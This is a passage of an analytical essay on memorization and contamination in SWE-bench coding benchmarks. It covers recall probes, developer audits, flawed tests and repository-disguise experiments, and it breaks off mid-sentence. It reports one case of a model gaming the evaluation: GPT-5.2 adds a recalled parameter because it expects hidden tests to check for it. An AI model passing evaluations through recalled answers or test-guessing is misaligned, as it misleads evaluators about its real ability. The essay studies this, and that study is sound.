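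The drop might even be larger between repositories of equal size. The paper gives file counts for only three of the six sets, and the set of seven other Python projects isn't one of them. But one of those projects, PyTorch, is very large, so the models may have had more files to choose from in that set than in the C# projects.

These explanations have little to do with skill in C#. Even an expert C# programmer couldn't name the right file in a project she had never seen, unless the issue revealed it.

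### Reproducing code

In the second probe, models write code instead of naming a path. Liang and colleagues take the file that needs changing and delete the functions that the gold patch modifies. They give the model the issue, the names of the missing functions and the rest of the file, and it has to write the functions in full. Its score, the 5-gram overlap, is the percentage of runs of five consecutive tokens in its answer that also occur in the fixed version of the code. Eight of the ten models took this test, and the table shows five of them.

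| Model | Verified | Newer issues | Other Python projects | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 11.1% | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

The second probe also shows a drop from old to newer issues. Claude 4 Opus reproduces about twice as much of the code in Verified as of the code behind the newer issues. But unlike in the first probe, there is no drop from other Python projects to C#. All eight models had a higher overlap in C# than in the other Python projects, and GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had a higher overlap in C# than in Verified. If the 29-point drop in the first probe came from a general lack of C# in the models' memory, the overlap in C# should have been lower in the second probe too.

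The raw percentages aren't quite comparable between languages, because C# code contains a lot of predictable text, such as access modifiers, type declarations and braces, and a model will match some of it without having memorized it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline for matching by testing an open model, OLMo-3-32B, before and after the stage of training that included the code being tested. The model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions nearly word for word after that stage, but it already reproduced 1.2% before it, either because it had met similar code elsewhere or because the functions were easy to predict. The baseline also differed between the sets of code they tested, which covered five languages. Liang and colleagues have no such baseline for C#, so part of its higher overlap may be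 boilerplate.

Textual overlap can miss memorization as well. Meeus and colleagues also ran the generated functions to see whether they behaved like the originals. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and the code, behaved the same but were written differently, and only the version of the model trained on the originals produced them.

Another reason for caution about the high overlap on Verified is that the gold patch usually changes only part of a function, and the rest may have been in the repository for years. A model can therefore score well by remembering the old function without remembering the fix.

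Liang and colleagues' second measurement deals with both problems. They measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the fixed function and with the buggy one, and subtract the second overlap from the first. The two versions are in the same language and share most of their lines, so the boilerplate and the unchanged code largely cancel out. A positive difference means the answer is closer to the fix.

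On Verified, the Claude models are roughly 2 to 6 points closer to the fixed code, and the OpenAI models about 2 points or less. On the newer issues, most models are closer to the buggy code, as would be expected if they had memorized an older version of the file. On C#, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are about 3 to 5 points closer to the fixed code, a larger gap than on Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data may contain more of the corrected C# code than Anthropic's.

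This result suggests that memory can help in C# too, perhaps more than in Python for some models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the issue describes what should change, and a model that understands the issue will write something closer to the fix even without having seen the fix. But the newer Python issues also describe what should change, and most models show the opposite tendency on those.

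In the third probe, which covers only Verified, models continue the code that leads up to each fix. The Claude models improved with each generation, from an exact match in 12.1% of tasks for 3.5 Sonnet and 12.3% for 3.7 Sonnet to 21.4% for 4 Sonnet and 31.6% for 4 Opus. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored between 17% and 19%. Without results on newer issues, we can't tell how much of the improvement is just better guessing. The first and third probes also rank the models differently on recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the right file more often than GPT-4o but continued the code correctly less often.

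Outside Python and C#, a little indirect evidence comes from Java. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts of 19 coding benchmarks and measured how abruptly the answers of eight open models got worse. They assume that trivial changes break memorized answers but not answers the model has worked out. Defects4J, a benchmark of bugs from Java projects that researchers have long suspected models know from their training data, had sensitivity scores of only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. The assumption is debatable because, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model might also react badly to small changes if it never understood the problem. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a famous benchmark in any language must produce a large memory effect.

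### Giving the model a list of files

A model that can't name the right file may not know which files exist. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested this by running the probe twice on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with only the issue and once with the issue and a list of all the paths in the repository. In both runs, the models were allowed to name several files but not to open any.

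Besides Verified, the researchers used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large collection of bugs. They took 100 from each of five Python-based projects outside SWE-bench (Ansible, Apache Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain), and one researcher replaced any that were too vague to act on. They also used 109 tasks from the January 2025 edition of SWE-rebench, a regularly updated set of GitHub issues, and 50 from the September 2025 edition. They say the models' training data ended no later than November 2024, so the models should not have seen the SWE-rebench tasks in training.

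These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those for 3.7 Sonnet are similar.

| Task set | At least one correct file, issue only | At least one, with file list | All correct files, issue only | All, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
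| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the scores for finding all the files. Given only the issue, both models scored more than five times as high on Verified as on BeetleBox. But finding all the files is easier on Verified for a reason unrelated to memory: most of its gold patches change only one file, so a model that finds one file has usually found them all. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one file, it found every file 89% of the time on Verified and only 28% of the time on BeetleBox. The BeetleBox fixes probably involve more files, and the paper doesn't adjust for that.

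Finding at least one file is the fairer comparison, though it still favors fixes that involve more files, because they offer more chances of a hit. On this measure, when the model sees only the issue, it scores 30 points higher on Verified than on BeetleBox and 38 points higher than on the January edition of SWE-rebench. With the file list, the lead over BeetleBox falls to 15 points and the lead over the January tasks disappears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does slightly better on the January tasks than on Verified, by an amount well within chance. The January results contradict the paper's statement that results on Verified are always significantly better.

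Much of the advantage on Verified therefore seems to come from knowing which files exist. In a normal SWE-bench run, the model can list and search the files, so this knowledge saves it some steps but will less often decide whether it solves the task. Neither the 38-point lead nor Liang and colleagues' 52-point gap between Verified and C# can be read as a difference in resolve rate. Liang and colleagues ran the C# probe only without a file list. Rerunning it with one would be a simple way to test whether unpredictable folders explain the drop.

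The study can't separate memory of the tasks from familiarity with the repositories, because it includes no new issues from the 12 SWE-bench projects. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the models must be recalling the tasks, since all the projects are popular and familiarity should help with the others too. But popularity isn't a very precise control, because Django has been public since 2005 and LangChain only since 2022, so models have had far more time and text from which to learn Django's layout.

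The newer issues in Liang and colleagues' study partly address this gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's filtered accuracy was 59% on Verified but only 35% on newer issues from the same projects. So familiarity with Django and the other projects can hardly be the whole explanation, unless their code has changed so much that this familiarity no longer helps.

In a 2025 search of the training data for StarCoder, an open model, Xin Zhou and colleagues found material from 10.6% of the tasks in Verified and 8.7% of those in SWE-bench as a whole, according to Prathifkumar and colleagues. This confirms contamination, but StarCoder is an early and small model, and the figure is weak evidence about commercial models, whose developers keep their training data private.

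### Recall in newer models

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tests for memorization by asking a model the same question repeatedly. A model that has memorized a fix should give the same patch every time, while one that works the problem out should give varying patches, because small differences in how the hardware runs the model affect its answers even with random sampling turned off.

Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from Verified, five times each, in separate conversations with only the text of the issue. The nine included three that other models had reportedly reproduced from memory (two of them are examples in OpenAI's audit), three with faulty tests and three controls. The contamination score for each task is

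C = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

where g is the average similarity of the patches to the gold patch, d is how much the five patches differ from each other, and s is the spread in their similarity to the gold patch.

For each of two Django tasks, the model's five patches were identical to one another and very close to the gold patch, with similarity scores of 1.000 and 0.956. One of the two was the username bug with the misplaced dollar sign. The model answered in about five seconds, without any analysis. In separate runs that applied the patches to the real repositories and ran the tests, all ten attempts on these two tasks passed, although the model had not been shown the code, and none of the 35 attempts on the other seven tasks passed.

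A fix as small as the one for the username bug has few plausible versions, so identical answers alone don't prove that the model recalled it. But the patches also had to fit files that the model couldn't open, so it must at least have recalled what the surrounding code looked like.

For one Astropy task, the model gave nearly the same answer every time, but the answer was not the gold patch and didn't apply to the repository. Song thinks the model had memorized a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. This task scored 0.641, but the formula has a weakness, because it gives 0.5 to a model that repeats itself exactly even if its patch has nothing in common with the gold patch. In the third suspected task, also from Astropy, the model wrote five different patches and scored 0.509, so Song classifies it as real reasoning.

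Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks, but the result is circular because Song used the scores to decide which tasks counted as contaminated. Under the original labels, one task suspected of contamination scores below two that were not. Nine hand-picked tasks also can't show how common such recall is. The staged recall test by Chen and colleagues is a better guide to that. In it, every model recalled details of the patch or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks in Verified. Song's two Django tasks do show that recall can be good enough to pass the tests without access to the repository.

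The models of late 2026 can reproduce much more than a short fix. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty folder, with no internet access, and asked them to build a complete program. The 186 tasks cover 11 languages, and each is derived from a public GitHub repository. To look for memorization, they measured containment, the share of all runs of 12 consecutive tokens in the model's code that also occur in the original repository.

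| Model | Highest containment in any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 51.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 61.2% |

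None of the six models left out of the table exceeded 50% on any task either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many tasks as Fable 5, but never had more than 14.4% of its code in common with the original. There are evidently many ways to write these programs, so a model whose code almost completely matches the original has very likely memorized it.

Opus 4.6, the model that recited the two Django fixes for Song, never scored above 33.3%. So a model can recall famous bug fixes without being able to reproduce whole codebases, and a low score on one recall test doesn't rule out a high score on another.

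The repositories behind these tasks are much less famous than Django. Half of them have fewer than about 800 stars on GitHub, and only a tenth, or about 19, have more than 5,200. Since Fable 5 exceeded 50% containment on 30 tasks, at least 11 of those tasks must come from projects with 5,200 stars or fewer. If a model can memorize such little-known projects, it has probably memorized parts of the much better-known ones in SWE-bench Multilingual.

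It is unclear whether these models remember Python projects better than projects in other languages, because Ding and colleagues don't report containment by language. Such a breakdown could test this fairly directly, since every task follows the same procedure and the same models attempted all of them. However, Python accounts for 103 of the 186 tasks, and some of the other languages have only a handful.

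Containment, the share of a model's code that matches the original, showed little connection with success. Fable 5's solve rate was 0.6 points lower on tasks where more than half of its code matched the original than on its other tasks. Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Each model had only 24 to 30 high-containment tasks, so these differences have standard errors of around 10 points and are compatible with either no benefit or quite a large one. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty. If the models mainly remember larger, better-known projects, and those are harder to rebuild, the added difficulty could hide a real benefit from memory.

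## Audits by model developers and evaluators

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The top score had risen by only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. Its audit found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of Verified from memory, and that many of the tasks the models still failed had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix has an advantage when the tests accept little else.

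### What the models reproduced

The audit covered GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 tried to get each model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 had the task's ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns and could change its approach after each answer, for example by rewording the question or supplying the first words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, from none to strong. Since GPT-5 could have given away the solution, a second judge checked the answers rated strong for leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the ones the company published.

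OpenAI published one strong example for each model, and the examples show different things. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the gold patch for the Django username bug, including the line numbers, which clearly shows recall of that specific task.

GPT-5.2 received part of the title of another Django issue, about a login function that shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the same two-line check as the gold patch, but put the check in the wrong place. OpenAI still calls this the exact gold patch. GPT-5.2 put the check before the lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address, instead of after them as the original developer did. A call that passes an email address instead of a username would therefore fail even with the right password.

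For an Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The fix deletes those lines, which were already in the repository. In a normal run, the model could have read them by opening the file. It could also have learned them from any copy of Astropy made before the fix. The example shows detailed memory of the project's code, but it is weak evidence that the model remembered the fix.

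OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong recall, or any recall, for any of the models. The examples establish that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many tasks recall affects. If it affects 5 tasks, it could add at most 1 point to a score; if it affects 100, it could add as many as 20. The examples also don't show which model memorized the most. OpenAI chose the three models because they are not reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and it acknowledges that they probably differ considerably in ability.

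Even a full count would need a baseline. Asking the models the same kinds of questions about issues written after their training would show how often GPT-5 can lead a model to guess correctly when it has never seen the answer. To address the gap between languages, the audit would also have to include SWE-bench Multilingual, which it doesn't. In a benchmark run, unlike in the audit, nobody who knows the answer is prompting the model, but the model does have the surrounding code, which may help it recall the fix better than a task ID does.

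### How flawed tests reward recall

For the other half of the audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 tasks, a fix passes the tests only if it is written in one particular way. One Pylint issue is a request to include type hints in diagrams of a program. The tests import a function the original developer created called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. Without that function, the test file doesn't load, so even a solution that produces correct diagrams fails. Both the SWE-bench team and the reviewers of Verified had tried to remove tasks like this.

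In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three problems with one function in a single pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail the tests. The remaining 7 tasks have other faults.

Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but only one has memorized the original fixes. That model passes these tasks because it can reproduce the name or meet the unstated requirement. The other will usually fail them, so its score will understate its skill.

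OpenAI quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on django-14725, the `edit_only` task. The model recalled the parameter and noticed that the code was a development version of Django 4.1, which might predate the parameter. It then decided to add the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour. A developer who solved the same problem with a differently named parameter would have failed the task despite writing working code.

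GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, memorization would account for 6.2 points of its score on Verified. The actual contribution from these tasks may well be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a conventional name, and OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one task. The 6.2 points also exclude any help memory gives on tasks with sound tests.

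The scores of later models are harder to explain without some knowledge of the fixes. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6% on Verified. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 tasks in a typical run and must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. If it had failed all 82, its Verified score would have been below its 87.3% on Multilingual, and Python's lead would have disappeared.

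This calculation attributes as much to memorization as the audit can support, and it assumes that models cannot solve flawed tasks without memory. OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 attempts. A stronger model might pass some without memory by following a project's naming conventions more closely, or by noticing and fixing related bugs that the task doesn't mention. Some Multilingual tasks may also have flawed tests, and models may be passing those from memory too.

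The same reasoning doesn't work for the 20-point gap of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 185 of the 500 tasks in Verified, so it could have failed every flawed task and still reached 63%. If it failed most of them, the flaws lowered its Python score, and fairer tests would have widened the gap.

Like OpenAI, the research institute Epoch AI has a low opinion of Verified. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page that describes its own runs. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI's audit found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and it covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. Any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit evidently don't stop a model from passing.

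Epoch AI also deletes all repository history from after the issue and blocks network access. That history can include the gold patch, which a model that can run commands could otherwise copy, and a copied patch would look just like a remembered one.

Developers also haven't always run the same tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't work reliably on its systems, and notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These differences probably have little effect on scores. For GPT-5 Mini, dropping Epoch AI's 16 tasks would change the score by 0.1 points, although in the worst case the effect could reach 3.2 points, as large as some of the 2026 gaps between languages.

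### Anthropic's screens of Verified and Multilingual

Anthropic has looked for memorized answers in both Verified and Multilingual, so its results are directly relevant to the gap between languages. It describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the testing report that accompanies the model. Anthropic had tried to remove benchmark material from the training data but still found signs of memorization in Verified, Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also covers several languages.

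Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The model looks for code that matches word for word where other solutions were possible, and for distinctive comments. Anthropic instructs it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program flags patches that copy a lot of the gold patch's comments. Anthropic applies both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, and counts a task as potentially memorized if either check flags any of these attempts.

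Anthropic set the threshold at 0.7 so that the screen would miss few cases. At that threshold, the screen removes 8% to 15% of each benchmark, or 40 to 75 of the 500 tasks in Verified and about 24 to 45 of the 297 that Anthropic ran from Multilingual. The exact shares appear only in a chart, but the range makes it unlikely that memory helps only on Python.

The shares of flagged tasks on the two benchmarks can differ by at most 7 percentage points, which would happen if Verified is at 15% and Multilingual at 8%. In that case, if the screen finds every memorized task and Mythos Preview would have failed all of them without its memory, memory would add 7 points more to the Python score than to the Multilingual one, slightly more than the model's whole lead of 6.6 points. If the model could have solved 80% of the flagged tasks anyway, the advantage would drop to 1.4 points. If the shares are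 reversed, memory helps more on Multilingual.

Anthropic also rescored the models without the flagged tasks. Mythos Preview's scores stayed roughly the same, so its Python lead probably remains. The older models' scores went up because they had done worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that the older models couldn't solve.

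Another possible reason the older models did badly on those tasks is that some of the tests accept only one way of writing a fix. Any patch that passes such tests has to resemble the gold patch, so the screen is more likely to flag it. Some of the flagged tasks may therefore be ones that OpenAI found to be flawed. A model could still have passed them from memory, but the resemblance would be weaker evidence of memorization.

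Without the flagged tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. On Verified, that lead is 13.1 points. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, which seems fair for the memorization its screen can detect. But the lead doesn't measure how much memorization helps each model in total. If both models pass a task because they memorized the same fix, the task raises both scores without changing the lead.

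Screens of this kind miss some memorized fixes and flag some that were not memorized. A short fix, such as the one for the username bug, can match the gold patch by chance. Multilingual's gold patches tend to be shorter than SWE-bench's, so chance matches may be more common in Multilingual. If so, the two benchmarks could have equal shares of flagged tasks even though more of the Python tasks were memorized. Running the same screen on fresh tasks in each language would show how often it produces false positives.

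The screen can also miss a model that has memorized what a fix does but writes its own version. In the `edit_only` task, one memorized name could be enough to pass, even if the rest of the patch doesn't resemble the original.

A flagged task also does not always mean that memorization raised the score. Anthropic describes a case in which the model worked out, built and tested its own solution before reproducing the exact helper functions from the gold patch. Its own solution might well have passed.

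Anthropic has published less about the models that followed. In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), Anthropic writes that its screens flagged some tasks in all three benchmarks and that Opus 4.7 still leads Opus 4.6 without them, but it does not give the share of tasks flagged or the filtered scores. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the screening, but it reports scores for both models that add to the record of the gap.

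| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Gap in points | Gap as a share of Multilingual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 77.8% | 3.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 87.3% | 6.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 80.5% | 7.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 84.4% | 4.2 | 27% |

Mythos Preview's wider gap now looks less like an exception. The last column also weakens an argument against memorization. The gap was 35% of the Multilingual failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the much lower share for Opus 4.6 suggested that something other than memorization had caused most of it. But the share for Opus 4.7 is 36%, so the fall was evidently not a lasting trend. This doesn't show that memorization is responsible, since the last unsolved Multilingual tasks may be harder.

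OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain from their conclusions. OpenAI competes with the makers of two of the models it questioned, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In Anthropic's comparison of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 57.7% on Pro, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. But OpenAI was also criticizing a benchmark it had created, and much of its evidence comes from its own model. It printed the models' answers next to the gold patches, so readers can easily spot the misplaced check in GPT-5.2's answer.

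Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new model's gains were real. Its admission that it found memorized material in all three benchmarks goes against that interest, so the admission deserves more trust than the reassurance that followed. The reassurance depends on a Claude model's judgement, and outsiders can't check the flagged tasks because the card doesn't identify them.

### SWE-bench Pro and SWE Atlas

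On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's questioning found recall to be much rarer and less detailed than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This may be partly because Pro's patches are longer, since a model could remember both projects equally well and still reproduce only the shorter patch in full. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company behind Pro, compared patch sizes for a newer benchmark of their own. Its refactoring tasks, which ask a model to reorganize code without changing what it does, involve over twice as many changed lines as Pro's tasks and 30 times as many as Verified's, so Pro's patches are roughly 15 times as long as Verified's.

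Anthropic's screen also gives less reason to think that Pro is clean. The flagged shares for Pro, Verified and Multilingual all fall between 8% and 15%. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because Verified's share could be nearly twice Pro's. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Pro, in the same system card, as having "no public ground-truth leakage". An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on Pro and names possible memorization as a concern.

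SWE Atlas pairs newly written instructions with existing code. It has 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories, in which models answer questions about a codebase, write tests or refactor code. The refactoring tasks come from real pull requests, so their gold patches may be in the training data even though the instructions are not. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore compared passing patches with the gold patches. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines two patches share divided by the number of distinct lines across both, so an exact copy scores 1.

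| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.51 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.35 |
| Test writing | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0.11 |
| Test writing | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.08 |

Passing patches share more of their lines with the original developer's gold patch than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the refactoring results. Two 100-line patches that share 68 lines have a Jaccard similarity of only 68/132, or 0.52. So if the patches are about equally long, Opus 4.6's patches typically share about two thirds of their lines with the gold patch, and GPT-5.4's about half.

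Repeated lines in refactoring tasks don't necessarily come from memorization. Refactoring often moves existing code to a new place, so any correct answer will repeat many of the same lines, and 64% of these tasks also specify the interface that the new code must have. There are far more ways to write a test, which probably explains most of the difference between refactoring and test-writing tasks.

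The averages also don't rule out that the models memorized some of the patches. If a fifth of Opus 4.6's passing patches were exact copies and the rest had an average similarity of 0.39, the overall average would still be 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the results don't fit verbatim memorization, but acknowledge that they haven't proved the benchmark is free of contamination. The check does make it unlikely that models pass most of these tasks by reproducing the gold patch from memory.

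Looking up answers doesn't seem to have been a problem either. The researchers deleted the repositories' histories, but the models had internet access. Across two of the model runs, both with Codex, the model searched GitHub's raw files in 4 of 210 attempts, and all 4 failed.

Raghavendra and colleagues also break the scores down by language. GPT-5.4 passed 51.6% of the Python tasks, 50.9% of those in TypeScript and JavaScript, and 17.5% of those in C and C++. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 45.0%, 49.9% and 24.1%. The scores combine all three kinds of work, and the tasks may not be equally hard in each language. Still, on these tasks, where reciting a known bug fix is of little use, both models did much better in Python than in C and C++, but neither had a clear Python lead over TypeScript and JavaScript.

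## Experiments that disguise the repository

Recall tests and audits show that models remember parts of SWE-bench, but they don't measure how many points this adds to their scores. Researchers can estimate this by changing everything about a repository that a model might recognize, keeping the bug and the tests, and measuring how far the score falls. When Chen and colleagues did this with four models on SWE-bench Verified, resolve rates fell by 6 to 14 points. Part of that drop probably comes from the disguise itself, which may make the code harder to understand even for a model that remembers nothing.

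### How the disguise works

Chen and colleagues make four kinds of changes and test them both separately and together:

- **Rewording the issue.** A language model rephrases the issue, changes the order of the information and drops incidental details. A second model checks that every requirement is still there, and an engineer reads the result.
- **Renaming.** The project's own files, modules, classes and functions get new names. A program splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, with `Ledger` replacing `Query` everywhere else too. Names that belong to Python or to other libraries stay the same.
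- **Reordering.** Functions, classes and methods appear in a new random order, as far as the dependencies between them allow.
- **Rewriting the code.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

Renaming doesn't change the real files. A translator between the model and the repository replaces the names in everything the model reads and changes them back in everything the model writes, so the tests still run on the real Django.

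Reordering and rewriting alter the files, so Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on each altered version. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, so the change had neither broken the program nor accidentally fixed the bug. For each of the four kinds of changes, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with the originals.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reorder only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrite only the code it affects. The rewritten code may stand out from the code around it and hint at where the bug is. The measured loss from rewriting would then be too small.

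### Scores with and without the disguise

Each score for the disguised repositories is an average over three versions with different random changes. Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest evidence of memorization in a separate recall test.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
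| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | not tested |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | not tested |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | not tested |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | not tested |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
| Share of successes lost | 19% | 24% | 8% | 25% |

Renaming causes most of the drop in scores. DeepSeek's score falls no further under the full disguise than under renaming alone, although the losses from the four changes applied separately add up to 11.6 points.

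Gemini's 14-point loss is the largest, but it isn't an estimate for Verified as a whole. It also doesn't show that models lose more on tasks they recall, since GPT-5.4-mini lost about the same share of its successes on all 500 tasks. A better check would compare one model's losses on the tasks it recalls with its losses on the rest. Chen and colleagues could have made this comparison because they graded recall task by task, but they don't report it.

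### What the model can no longer recognize

Rewording the issue makes almost no difference, so the models evidently don't need its exact words. But they could still be recalling the fix. A reworded report of the username bug is still about Django's username validators, which may be enough for a model to recognize the task.

Renaming disrupts both instance recall and repository familiarity. It may prevent a model from matching the bug to a memorized fix, and it makes memorized locations, such as that of Django's validators, unusable. The 6 to 7 points lost to renaming therefore can't be divided between the two.

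Reordering and rewriting target memory of the code itself more narrowly. They keep the names, but a memorized patch may no longer fit the surrounding code. Each lowers scores by about 1 to 3 points, which suggests that models don't often succeed by copying the gold patch word for word. A model that remembers the idea behind a fix could still adapt it to the rewritten code.

The losses were small even though the models recalled a lot when Chen and colleagues questioned them. In that test, human experts divided each issue into pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. They showed the model the task's ID and the first few pieces, but not the repository. After each answer, they looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied, then decided whether to reveal more of the issue or ask for more specific evidence. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks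 in Verified and gave details of the patch or its tests on more than 18%.

The 65% is hard to interpret because naming an affected file counts as recall, and models can often guess the file. In Liang and colleagues' test, they did so for 39% of the newer issues. Chen and colleagues' experts also knew the answers and chose when to stop. Their paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, and neither it nor OpenAI's audit includes a baseline from fresh issues.

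Details of the patch are harder to guess, so the 18% is better evidence of instance recall. It amounts to at least 90 tasks per model, while rewriting the code reduces the number solved by at most 14 (2.8 points). The two figures are compatible if the models can solve most of the tasks they remember without relying on memory.

The task django-11999 shows what a model loses when it can't recognize a project. Django automatically gives each field with a fixed list of choices a method that returns the readable label for the current choice, such as `get_foo_display()` for a field called `foo`. A user reported that Django was overwriting their own version of this method.

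The fix is to check whether the method already exists before creating it. In the original repository, the model listed the files, searched for the method's name under `django/db/models/` and found the code almost immediately. In the disguised repository, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The model searched the whole project and its tests before opening the right file, then investigated further to confirm how the code worked. It submitted the same patch in both cases, after 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one.

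Here the model could succeed without familiarity with Django, but it was slower. This pattern is common. When the repository was disguised, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring it rather than editing or testing. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions to 100, so some of its failures may be runs that reached the limit of 250.

### Whether the disguise makes the tasks harder

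Programmers use names to work out what code is for. Even someone who has never used Django can guess that a `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software. A skilled developer with no memory of Django would therefore probably also do worse on the disguised version, for reasons unrelated to memorization.

The translator could cause failures too. It changes a name back only if it has already used that substitution during the run. If a model names a new function by following the disguised project's conventions, the translator may leave that name in the final patch. This is harmless on most tasks, but OpenAI's audit showed that some of Verified's hidden tests require one particular name.

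To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues from the March 2026 edition of the leaderboard introduced in *SWE-rebench* (2025). These issues appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model tested on them. The model resolved 19 issues (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder.

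One unchanged score is weak evidence for that. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss on the fresh issues would be

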